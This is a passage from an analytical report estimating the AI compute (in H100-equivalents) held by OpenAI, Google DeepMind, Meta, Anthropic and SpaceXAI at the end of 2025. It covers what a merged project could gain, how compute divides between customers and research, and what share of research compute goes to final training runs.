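The next step is to divide the running chips between Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organizations, and everything else. Alphabet, Google's parent, has told investors that "approximately half or just over half" of its machine-learning compute would go to Cloud in 2026. Its finance chief reportedly put the share for 2025 at about half. It isn't clear whether these are shares of computing capacity, electrical power or money.

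DeepMind's models run in both halves. Cloud rents out chips, but it also sells businesses access to Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models. The other half includes DeepMind's research, the Gemini chatbot and the AI summaries in Google Search, along with work that has little to do with DeepMind, such as choosing which ads to show. DeepMind's share of the whole is therefore a weighted average:

(Cloud's share × DeepMind's share of Cloud) + (non-Cloud share × DeepMind's share of non-Cloud)

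= (0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 0.46

Applied to 3.42 million H100e, 46% gives 1.57 million, which the full simulation turns into 1.58 million.

The 50% comes from Google. The 35% and the 57% are guesses, though not blind ones.

DeepMind's share of Google Cloud's computing power was probably under a half. The investment firm Menlo Ventures ranks Anthropic first in selling AI to businesses, OpenAI second and Google third, and Epoch AI agrees with the order, though not with the exact market shares. Anthropic's entire inference capacity was probably below 1 million H100e, and businesses using Gemini presumably needed less than that, out of the 1.6 to 2 million H100e that Cloud had. The model uses a range of 20% to 60% for DeepMind's share.

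The best clue to the non-Cloud half is the $16.8 billion that Alphabet spent in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", an accounting category that it says mainly reflects shared AI research and development. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year, including some $8 billion on compute, which corresponds to around 900,000 H100e. DeepMind's chips are much cheaper to use, because they are mostly TPUs and Google doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. If DeepMind spent anywhere near as much on compute as OpenAI, it could have had about a million H100e for research alone. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence, because nobody outside Google knows how much of the $16.8 billion went to salaries, data or legal costs.

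Even if this evidence is weak, it suggests that 57% may be too low. At that share, DeepMind would have slightly under a million H100e outside Cloud, so using a million for research would leave nothing for the chatbot or the search summaries. SemiAnalysis attributes an even larger share to DeepMind, with its training alone using about 40% of all Google's compute. That would be 80% of the non-Cloud half before counting any consumer products, leaving very little for Google's other uses.

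Those other uses are the main reason to doubt a high share. Google's advertising revenue is similar to Meta's, and Meta uses roughly half of its chips to choose content and ads. Google also runs AI in maps, translation and self-driving cars. It is also unclear which uses count as DeepMind's. Alphabet describes Gemini as "supporting the entire company", so a chip that runs Gemini inside Google Search could count toward either DeepMind or Search. Epoch AI counts it toward DeepMind.

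DeepMind would have had 1.1 million H100e with one-third of Google's running chips and 2.3 million with two-thirds, and Epoch AI considers both shares plausible. DeepMind needed 51% to match OpenAI's 1.74 million, so it is quite uncertain which of the two had more compute at the end of 2025, even though Google as a whole had far more than OpenAI.

### Meta's recommender systems

Meta poses the same problem, but there is no statement like Google's to start from. It owned about 2.3 million H100e, a fifth of it in AMD chips, and 1.72 million (74%) was probably running. Meta has no cloud division to supply, but it uses many of its chips for recommender systems, which decide what posts, videos and ads each user sees. Some of these are now large transformers, the type of neural network that underlies language models, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs. Its recommender systems support an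 advertising business worth over $200 billion a year.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Meta Superintelligence Labs uses 52% of Meta's running chips, or 0.89 million H100e, with an interval from 33% to about 80%. Epoch AI describes this range as rough and "vibe-sy", and the evidence is thin. In mid-2025, some industry analysts said on a podcast that 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs went to recommender systems. According to SemiAnalysis, roughly half of the compute Meta added that year went to the lab.

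Meta said in early 2025 that most of the year's capital spending would go to its "core business" rather than generative AI. The lab could still have received more than half of the chips. Suppose that 70% of the spending was on AI and the core business received 51% of the total. That 51% would include the 30% that wasn't for AI, so only 21% of the total would have gone to AI for recommender systems. This is 30% of the AI spending, which leaves 70% for the lab. Meta's statement is also compatible with a much smaller share for the lab.

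Meta made the statement before it changed course later in 2025, when it hired AI researchers at great expense and Mark Zuckerberg promised its new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". It is unclear how many chips the lab had received by December.

The lab may also have used some rented chips. Meta signed contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius (another neocloud) that will cost roughly $7 billion to $8 billion a year once fully running, but little of this capacity seems to have been available in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, two customers accounted for 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's $2 billion in revenue, and no other customer accounted for more than 10%. The top two were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, so Meta was paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of its CoreWeave contract's full rate.

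The model uses a median spending rate of $1.06 billion a year for all of Meta's rented chips, with a one-in-four chance that Meta was renting none. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, the median buys about 90,000 H100e, which brings the lab's total to roughly 1 million H100e.

Meta's split affects the ratio of the labs' total computing power to the largest lab's less than Google's split does. Even if Meta's lab had used every chip that Meta owned and had running, it would have had about as much computing power as OpenAI, so it was very unlikely to be the largest. Each additional 10 percentage points of Meta's computing power assigned to its lab adds about 170,000 H100e to the labs' total and 0.1 to the ratio.

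### Anthropic and SpaceXAI

The estimate for Anthropic, 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, comes from a memo OpenAI sent to its investors. OpenAI had an obvious motive to make its rival look small, and Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

About half of this power probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide roughly 750 H100e per MW. The rest ran Nvidia chips and TPUs, which provide about 980. At the average of 865 H100e per MW, the median power of 1,377 MW gives 1.19 million H100e. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.30 million to 1.11 million, so the estimate depends much more on the power figure.

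Amazon's construction for Anthropic supports an estimate that Anthropic had more than a million H100e in total. An Indiana campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips by the end of the year, or 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic was probably its only significant user. A Mississippi site with another 200,000 H100e probably served Anthropic too. Neither figure includes the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic rented from Amazon and Google.

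Anthropic's spending suggests a lower estimate. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI paid, while its 1.4 GW of power is 74% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's, but it isn't known how much of the gap this explains. If Anthropic had only 42% of OpenAI's compute, it had about 730,000 H100e, below the low end of its interval.

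SpaceXAI is the easiest of the five to estimate, because much of the information comes from SpaceX's own disclosures. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, and the first phase of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s. Together they come to 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for other sites and rented chips, and allows for a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running.

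Its methodology puts the total at 635,000 H100e, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The announcement gives 615,000, with an interval of 551,000 to 700,000. The lower figure may come from a version of the model without the second phase, since 554,000 and 61,000 add up to 615,000. Epoch AI's changelog lists only the initial release of September 3, 2026, and doesn't explain the difference. Using 635,000 would change the combined-to-largest ratio by about 0.01.

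### The five labs compared with the largest

The five medians add up to 6.13 million H100e, 3.5 times the 1.74 million of OpenAI, the largest. For a merged project to reach a tenfold gain, the other three factors (the share of chips in the run, the run's length and its utilization) would together need to provide a further 2.8-fold increase.

That is a bit higher than the 3.25 in Dean's projections for the end of 2027, and below the 4 to 5 that Berg and Ho expect from consolidation. To reach their multiple with OpenAI as the largest lab, the merged project would have needed another 0.8 to 2.6 million H100e from outside the five labs. That could have come from Microsoft and Amazon, which have AI labs of their own, though Epoch AI says it knows little about how much compute those labs use. If they had, for illustration, half a million H100e each, including them would raise the ratio to 4.1.

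The table shows how much the ratio changes when one lab's estimate at a time moves to either end of its 90% interval and the other four stay at their medians.

| Lab moved | Ratio with the lab at its lower bound | Ratio with the lab at its upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.6 (DeepMind becomes the largest) | 3.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.2 | 2.8 (DeepMind becomes the largest) |
| Anthropic | 3.3 | 3.8 |
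| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| SpaceXAI | 3.5 | 3.6 |

An error in the estimate for one of the three smaller labs changes only the total, but an error for OpenAI or DeepMind can also change the largest lab's figure, which the total is divided by. If DeepMind had 2.55 million H100e and the other labs matched their median estimates, the total would rise to 7.09 million, but the ratio would fall to 2.8 because the total would be divided by DeepMind's figure instead of OpenAI's smaller one.

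The ambiguity in Friar's gigawatt figures has little effect on the ratio, because if OpenAI had much less than 1.74 million, DeepMind would be the largest lab instead. With OpenAI at 1.05 million, the ratio would still be 3.4. The ratio would remain 3.5 if DeepMind's share of Google's non-Cloud chips were 70% rather than 57%, which would give DeepMind about 1.8 million and put it ahead of OpenAI.

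The central figure of 3.5 is probably a little too high. It uses OpenAI's median as the size of the largest lab, but DeepMind's interval is wide enough that there is a good chance DeepMind had more computing power. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, there is roughly an even chance that the largest lab had more than 1.9 million H100e, and a typical ratio is closer to 3.3.

Some of the errors are correlated. If chips generally take longer to install than Epoch AI assumes, then DeepMind and Meta had fewer chips running, and OpenAI had fewer of the efficient Blackwells. But an error that affects several labs in the same direction mostly cancels out in a ratio. If installation takes about two quarters at all three labs, the ratio is about 3.7.

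Changing several labs' estimates at once can produce more extreme ratios. If every lab stays within its interval, the lowest possible ratio is 2.3, with DeepMind at its upper bound and the other four at their lower bounds. The highest is about 4.6, with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta each at 1.25 million H100e and SpaceXAI at 700,000. Both combinations are very unlikely.

### How a ratio near ten arises

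The five labs did not use most of the world's AI chips. Other chips served smaller AI developers, image and video generation, and research in fields such as biology.

A project that included those as well would have had 9.2 times as much compute as OpenAI if chips took one quarter to install, which would mean 16 million H100e were running worldwide. If installation took two quarters, 12 million would have been running, and the project would have had 6.9 times as much compute as OpenAI.

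If the lag is one quarter, the five labs used 38% of the world's running chips. If it is two quarters, their medians add up to 51%, but OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta would have had fewer running chips than their median estimates, so the true share was probably still under half.

Dividing the computing power that companies own by the amount one lab uses can produce ratios of eight, ten or more. For example, the five hyperscalers owned 14.2 million H100e, which is 8.1 times what OpenAI used. Comparing ownership with use is an easy mistake to make because both sets of figures come from the same organization and are in the same unit.

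| What is divided by OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e | Million H100e | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the five labs used | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| Chips the five hyperscalers had running, with a one-quarter lag | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| Chips running worldwide, with a two-quarter lag | 12 | 6.9 |
| Chips the five hyperscalers had bought | 14.2 | 8.1 |
| Chips running worldwide, with a one-quarter lag | 16 | 9.2 |
| Chips the five hyperscalers had bought, plus those OpenAI and Anthropic rented | 17.1 | 9.8 |
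| Chips sold worldwide | 20 | 11.5 |

Two mismatches inflate the ratio of 8.1. First, it compares chips bought with chips running. If the hyperscalers' share of the world's chips, which Epoch AI puts at 71%, is the same for running chips, they had 11.4 million running, and the ratio drops to 6.5. Second, the hyperscalers' chips also serve advertisers, shoppers and thousands of cloud customers, whereas OpenAI's figure covers only OpenAI. This explains most of the remaining gap between 6.5 and 3.5.

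The ratio of 9.8 also counts most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's rented chips twice, since they are in the 14.2 million already.

Anyone who counts all of a company's chips should do the same for the largest competitor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes three broad uses for a hyperscaler's chips (cloud rental, its own AI labs, and AI in its other products) and says that their relative size is "quite unclear". Google could in principle move chips from cloud rental and its other products to DeepMind without a merger, but moving all of them would require breaking contracts and weakening its products.

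If Google had given DeepMind all 3.42 million H100e it had running, DeepMind would have had about twice as much computing power as OpenAI. The five labs together would then have had at most 2.3 times as much as DeepMind, and slightly less because Anthropic would have lost the chips it was renting from Google.

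## How much is committed to customers and products?

To put more chips on a training run, a lab has to take them from other work. A merged project could use a larger share of its chips for the run by turning customers away. How much it would gain depends on how many chips serve customers now and how hard it would be to stop serving them.

### Research and customers inside the labs

According to Epoch AI, about half of the $16.3 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2025 went to research and development and the other half to inference. In 2024, the larger share went to research. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100e.

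OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company expected to roughly triple its compute spending in 2026, to $50 billion. How it divides that sum isn't public. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing and has since put the listing off until 2027, so it hasn't had to publish its accounts.

Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of 60 to 40. In October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus that a company must publish before selling shares in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the filing to break down the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% and free users for up to another 7%. At least 66%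 went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its model, Claude.

A year earlier, paying customers had accounted for up to 44%. Their share fell because total compute spending rose 3.8-fold, while spending on serving them rose 2.3-fold, so they didn't lose chips. Anthropic says customers wanted more than its chips could supply throughout this period. It could presumably have earned more by moving chips from research to customers, but it mostly chose not to.

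Only rough evidence is available for the other three labs. In Epoch AI's central estimate, 0.6 million of DeepMind's 1.58 million H100e ran Gemini for Google Cloud's business customers. That leaves at most 62% for research, and less after subtracting what the Gemini chatbot and the summaries in Google Search use. SemiAnalysis's claim that DeepMind's training used 40% of all Google's compute would put the research share at 87%, so the two estimates are inconsistent.

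According to SpaceX's prospectus, its AI division's spending on "infrastructure and cloud computing" grew in 2025 by $1.44 billion for research and development and by $412 million for serving customers. Research and development accounted for 78% of that increase, although the figures exclude depreciation of the chips themselves and include the social network X. Meta publishes no comparable figures for its lab.

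| Developer | Period | Share of compute for research | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | About 50% | Compute spending |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 60% | Compute spending, from press reports |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At least 66% | Compute spending, from its prospectus |
| Google DeepMind | End of 2025 | At most 62% | Epoch AI's central estimate of chips |
| SpaceXAI | 2025 | 78% | Growth in some categories of spending |
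| MiniMax | First three quarters of 2025 | 79% | Compute spending, from listing documents |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 95% | Compute spending, from listing documents |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, have far fewer customers. Judging by their figures, a developer can have a high research share simply because it has little to sell yet.

If the 2025 shares are accurate, customers used about 2.1 million H100e at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and SpaceXAI at the end of the year. If Meta's lab used between none and half of its million H100e for products, customers and products took up 2.1 to 2.6 million of the five labs' 6.13 million, or 34% to 42%. The other 3.5 to 4.0 million went to developing models. This assumes that a dollar buys as much compute for research as for inference, which is reasonable when both use the same fleet.

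### Chips outside the labs

If chips took one quarter to install, about 10 million H100e were running outside the five labs at the end of 2025. Google's and Meta's other activities, such as cloud rental and recommender systems, account for roughly 2.7 million of these, and Chinese owners for about 0.8 million. Epoch AI does not fully break down the rest, but lists open-weight models among the likely uses.

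Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months. If a merged project stopped serving the public, many customers would probably switch to these models and try to rent chips to run them. A government that also wanted those chips would compete with the labs' former customers.

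OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also run on chips that cloud companies operate for their own customers. Whether these chips belong in a lab's total depends on who pays for them, who earns the revenue and who decides what they run.

For OpenAI, the case for counting these chips has weakened. Microsoft pays for and controls them, and OpenAI stopped getting its fifth of the revenue when the two companies renegotiated in April 2026. Before that, one could argue that the chips did the same job as OpenAI's own inference fleet. Counting them anyway, at Epoch AI's high estimate of 25% of OpenAI's fleet, would raise OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 to 2.2 million H100e and lower the ratio of the five labs' total to OpenAI's from 3.5 to 3.0.

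Anthropic pays for the chips that serve Claude on its partners' clouds. It books all the revenue from these sales and reportedly gives the cloud companies about half the gross margin, a share that came to $360 million in 2025. If the gross margin was 40% to 80%, that share was 20% to 40% of sales, so sales were between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates roughly $1 billion, a little over a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Because inference took 40% of Anthropic's compute, serving Claude on these clouds used about a tenth of the total.

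The share may have grown since. OpenAI has claimed that Anthropic's annualized revenue of $30 billion in early 2026 would be $8 billion lower under OpenAI's accounting method, which implies that partners brought in more than a quarter of Anthropic's sales.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google operate these chips, so a government that wanted to use them for a training run would need those companies' cooperation as well as the labs'.

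### Rentals between rivals

Competing labs already rent chips from one another. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1 from SpaceX, and the rental also covers part of Colossus 2. The price is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

The two companies then expanded the deal several times. By October it was worth up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. The initial periods now run to January and March 2027, and after that either side can still leave on 90 days' notice.

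Google has agreed to rent 110,000 SpaceX GPUs for $920 million a month from October 2026. If these are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e, and Google is paying:

$920 million ÷ (280,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $4.50 per H100e-hour

That is about three times the going rate for long contracts in August 2025. Google owns more AI chips than any other company, so paying this much suggests it couldn't easily free up its own chips.

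SpaceX also rents chips to Reflection AI, a smaller developer, for $150 million a month. If Anthropic and Reflection pay the same price per H100e as Google, the three tenants will together use almost 1.3 million H100e. Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 will reach 1.8 million by early 2027, and Colossus 1 adds about 0.3 million. On those assumptions, SpaceX's own lab, SpaceXAI, would have about 0.8 million left, or two-fifths of the total. Its share could be much smaller if Anthropic negotiated a lower price.

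Rentals like these don't change the labs' combined compute, as long as the tenant is one of the five and uses the chips for its own models. They change the combined-to-largest ratio only if the largest lab gains or loses chips. The ratio would still have been 3.5 if Anthropic had been renting Colossus 1 at the end of 2025, but it would have been 3.0 if OpenAI had been the tenant. Rentals can therefore pool some compute without a merger, and the more chips the largest lab rents from the others, the less a merger would add.

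Anthropic's other contracts are harder to leave. It owes Google at least $114.5 billion through July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion through April 2036, whether or not it uses the chips. It can end either contract only if the supplier commits a material breach and fails to fix it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power and resell Claude, but also compete with Anthropic.

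These terms fix what Anthropic must pay, but apparently let it decide how to use the chips. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It has written software that distributes work across Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). According to a source in Axios' *AI's compute wars*, Anthropic schedules training around its customers' peak hours, so some chips may switch between training and serving customers within a day.

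Customers have made a much weaker commitment. Many pay by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads and writes. Kahn (2026) emphasizes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. Anthropic's long-term obligations are mostly to its suppliers.

### Is demand outgrowing the supply of chips?

If customers' demand grows faster than the stock of chips, labs will find it harder to keep most of their compute for research. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, concludes that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them about 3.4-fold.

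To estimate supply, Emberson and Sevilla imagine that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. These 3.4 million chips made up about 40% of the world's AI compute.

A model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole input at once, at a rate limited by the chips' arithmetic speed. It then writes the output one token at a time, at a rate limited by memory speed, because it must read its parameters from memory again for each token. An operator can overlap the two stages by processing new inputs while the model writes answers to earlier ones. A full cycle then takes as long as the total arithmetic or the total memory traffic, whichever takes longer.

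For a rack of 72 GB200s serving *B* users at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the times are roughly:

arithmetic: 1.5 × *B* milliseconds

memory: 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds

The two are equal at 869 users. Beyond that point, the rack's output levels off at 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 a second. Real racks are slower. Emberson and Sevilla fitted a fuller version of the model to 111 benchmark runs and estimated an output of 400,000 tokens a second.

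All the racks together could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second for requests of this length. For inputs of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of long programming tasks, the figure drops to 500 million. The world's arithmetic capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and its memory bandwidth grows 4.1-fold. The slower of the two limits growth in the long run, so the estimate of annual growth is 3.4-fold.

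The evidence on demand is weaker. The number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold in a year, and so has an outside estimate for all providers combined. Emberson and Sevilla also extrapolate from reports of how heavily Apple's and Meta's employees use AI to every software engineer in the world who uses it daily. They get 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, so with the longest inputs, demand could be up to eight times what the chips could supply.

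If both growth rates continued, the share of the world's chips needed to serve customers would about triple each year. That could hardly last two years, and Emberson and Sevilla expect prices for the largest models to rise and ordinary users to move to smaller ones.

The article, which Epoch AI labels as its authors' opinion rather than Epoch's, describes its estimates as highly uncertain. The comparison requires demand for a model of fixed size at a fixed price, but the token counts cover models whose sizes and prices vary. Much of the growth in tokens may come from small models writing short answers, such as Google's search summaries. Better software also lets the same chips serve more users, or a smaller model do the job of a larger one.

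Evidence from later in 2026 is mixed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, and raises the possibility that demand is nearing saturation. But the third quarter's 45% growth, if sustained, would more than quadruple revenue in a year, which is faster than the estimated growth in supply. Evans argues in *Ways to think about token pricing* that the shortage is temporary, because it came from sudden demand for one use, software development, and a trillion dollars or more of new data centers are on the way.

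Anthropic's accounts also show that demand can grow much faster than the compute that serves it. Its revenue rose 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while its spending on serving customers rose only 2.3-fold. Some of that gap arose because Anthropic was short of compute and couldn't serve everyone who wanted to pay.

### Could a merged project call these chips in?

One view is that the chips serving customers can't be diverted to other work, because the revenue from them pays for all the other chips. Anthropic's accounts support this view. In the first half of 2026, the company put at most 27% of its compute spending into serving customers and took in $16.3 billion from them, 1.8 times its entire compute bill. Turning those customers away would have saved very little, because Anthropic owes most of its suppliers the money regardless.

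The bills are also about to grow, and Anthropic can't pay them for long without customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a September Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and that about 80% of this was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

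It could still meet them for a while. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Before salaries and other costs, that would cover about 15 months of payments at $103 billion a year, or almost six years at the second quarter's rate of $5.6 billion a quarter. Either period is much longer than a 100-day training run. Revenue would therefore be a binding constraint only if the project depended on private money for its next generation of chips and the interruption either lasted a year or more or drove customers away for good.

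The opposing view is that a state with emergency powers could suspend commercial service and use the chips for training. The immediate cost looks affordable. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026. At that rate, and with Anthropic earning at its third-quarter pace, a 100-day suspension would cost the two companies about $30 billion in revenue, or 3% of the cost of the "trillion-dollar cluster" that Aschenbrenner wants Congress to fund.

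The harm to customers would be larger and is hard to estimate. Nearly 12,000 organizations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, many of them to write software. The government would need legal authority and continued public support to cut them off. Shutting down a service that much of the economy uses is a bigger step than transferring data centers under the Defense Production Act, as happens in *AI 2027*, and courts might treat it differently. The chips would also have to suit a single large run, and many may be too scattered.

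The project could start by ending service to free users, who account for up to 7% of Anthropic's compute spending, and could move paying customers to smaller models rather than cut them off.

Calling in these chips helps the case for pooling only if the largest lab can't do the same on its own. The difference is large, as the fleets at the end of 2025 show when OpenAI is the lab that goes it alone:

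| Who turns customers away | Merged project's compute for developing models, million H100e | OpenAI's, million H100e | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.5 to 4.0 | 0.87 | 4.1 to 4.6 |
| Both | 6.1 | 1.74 | 3.5 |
| Only the merged project | 6.1 | 0.87 | 7.0 |

A lab acting alone has more to lose by suspending service than a merged project of all five labs would. When Anthropic limited usage during peak hours, OpenAI announced that it would double its own limits. The merged project would have no leading American competitor, so it could suspend service with less risk of losing customers permanently.

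But a government with the power and money to suspend five labs' services could also suspend just one lab's. If it paid OpenAI to stop serving customers for the length of a training run, OpenAI's compute for developing models would double without a merger, and the ratio would return to 3.5.

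## How much of a lab's research compute goes into one training run?

A lab that stopped serving customers would still not put all its chips into one training run. Labs also use research compute for a lot of work that never reaches users. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the main kinds: running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, testing which ideas work before committing to them, and training models that are never released. Some jobs also fail and have to start again.

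Most of this work is meant to reduce the risk of the final run. A design that helps a small model may not help a large one, and a large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explaining on a podcast why labs do this work before committing to a large run: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing".

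### Final runs at three companies

Denain and Wu, who write for Epoch AI, compare what three companies spent on research compute with what they spent on the final runs of the models they released. (The dollar figures for final runs below are the share multiplied by the research total.)

| Company | Period | Research compute | Final runs | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
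| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI's $5 billion comes from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, which journalists later saw. According to Epoch AI, the documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute "amortized", or spread, over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research item $2 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, the total was $7 billion and the final runs' share was 7%. If it didn't spread the cost at all, the total was $4 billion and the share was 12%. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year.

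For the final runs, Epoch AI counted models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and the end of March 2025, because a model comes out some months after its training. GPT-4.5 dominates the total. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of FLOP, so it multiplied three ranges: 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric middle of each range gives

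63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

or about four-fifths of the $480 million. The low ends together give $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, so the 9.6% is a soft number. But even $1.2 billion would have been less than a quarter of OpenAI's research compute.

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They also publish most of their models, which makes the training compute easier to estimate. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Without Hailuo's training runs, the share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because the research total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo experiments. Z.ai's true share is probably a little below the estimated 12.3%, because its research total covers only computing services bought from other companies and leaves out its own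 hardware.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to use a larger share of their research compute on final runs, since they can copy what has worked elsewhere and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If the idea is right, a merged project would need to use more of its compute for experiments, leaving less for a very large pooled run, because it would have no American competitor ahead of it to learn from.

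### From FLOP to dollars

For most models, the estimates start from the number of FLOP and convert it into a cost:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The term in brackets is the number of operations one chip actually performs in an hour. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at 16 bits, a utilization of 15% to 35% for most training, and a price of $1.50 to $3. They draw the utilization and price at random 50,000 times and apply each draw to every model, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period.

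xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, the formula gives 560 million chip-hours and a cost of $1.1 billion. At 40% utilization and $1.50 per chip-hour, it gives 350 million chip-hours and $530 million, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $500 million. Reasonable assumptions can therefore lead to cost estimates that differ by a factor of two for the same run.

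Reinforcement learning makes the conversion harder. In this part of post-training, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Utilization is low because the chips spend much of their time on inference, generating the attempts. Denain and Wu put it at 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. The discrepancy hardly mattered when reinforcement learning was a small part of training, but it would matter a lot for newer models.

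Differences in utilization are also why a share of spending isn't a share of FLOP. A chip costs the same per hour whether it is busy or waiting for someone to fix a bug, and experiments involve more waiting than final runs do. If *s* is the final runs' share of spending and *r* is the utilization of other research divided by that of final runs, then

share of FLOP = *s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*)

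If OpenAI's other research ran at half the utilization of its final runs, the 9.6% figure implies that final runs performed 17.5% of the FLOP. If other research ran at a third of their utilization, final runs performed 24%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the actual utilization ratio, *r*.

The spending share is the more useful of the two for estimating how large a run could be, because it corresponds roughly to chip-hours and the run-size formula already has a separate factor for utilization.

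### A tenth of the budget, a third of the fleet

The 9.6% is an average over a year, but GPT-4.5 trained for about four months, so the figure does not mean that OpenAI had room for a run ten times larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024. If growth was smooth, OpenAI had about 200,000 in the middle of 2024, when the run was under way. A cluster of 63,000 H100s would have been nearly a third of that fleet, and the range of 40,000 to 100,000 corresponds to between a fifth and a half.

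Without a merger, OpenAI could therefore have made the run about three times larger by using all its chips, including those that served customers. The run could have been close to ten times larger, also without a merger, but only if OpenAI had used all those chips for it for a year.

### The largest known runs

The sizes of a few other runs are known well enough to compare with their developers' fleets. The table gives each run's size in H100-days, where one H100-day is one H100 working for a day. Runs known only in FLOP are converted by assuming 40% utilization. The last column shows how long the developer's whole fleet would have needed for the run.

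| Run | Size, million H100-days | Fleet at about that time, H100e | Days for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 7.7 | 200,000 | 38 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | More than 1.8 | 224,000 (Nvidia chips bought in 2024) | More than 8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 14.6 | 276,000 (Colossus 1) | 53 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Probably less than 7.7 | 820,000 | Probably less than 10 |

xAI came closest to using everything it had. Even so, the fleet it had built by the end of 2025 could have repeated Grok 4 in 24 days, and OpenAI's could have done it in a little over eight.

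The figure for Behemoth is a lower limit, because Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says only that the model used more than three times GPT-4's training compute. Even if the run was three times larger than that minimum, the chips Meta bought in 2024 could have completed it in less than a month.

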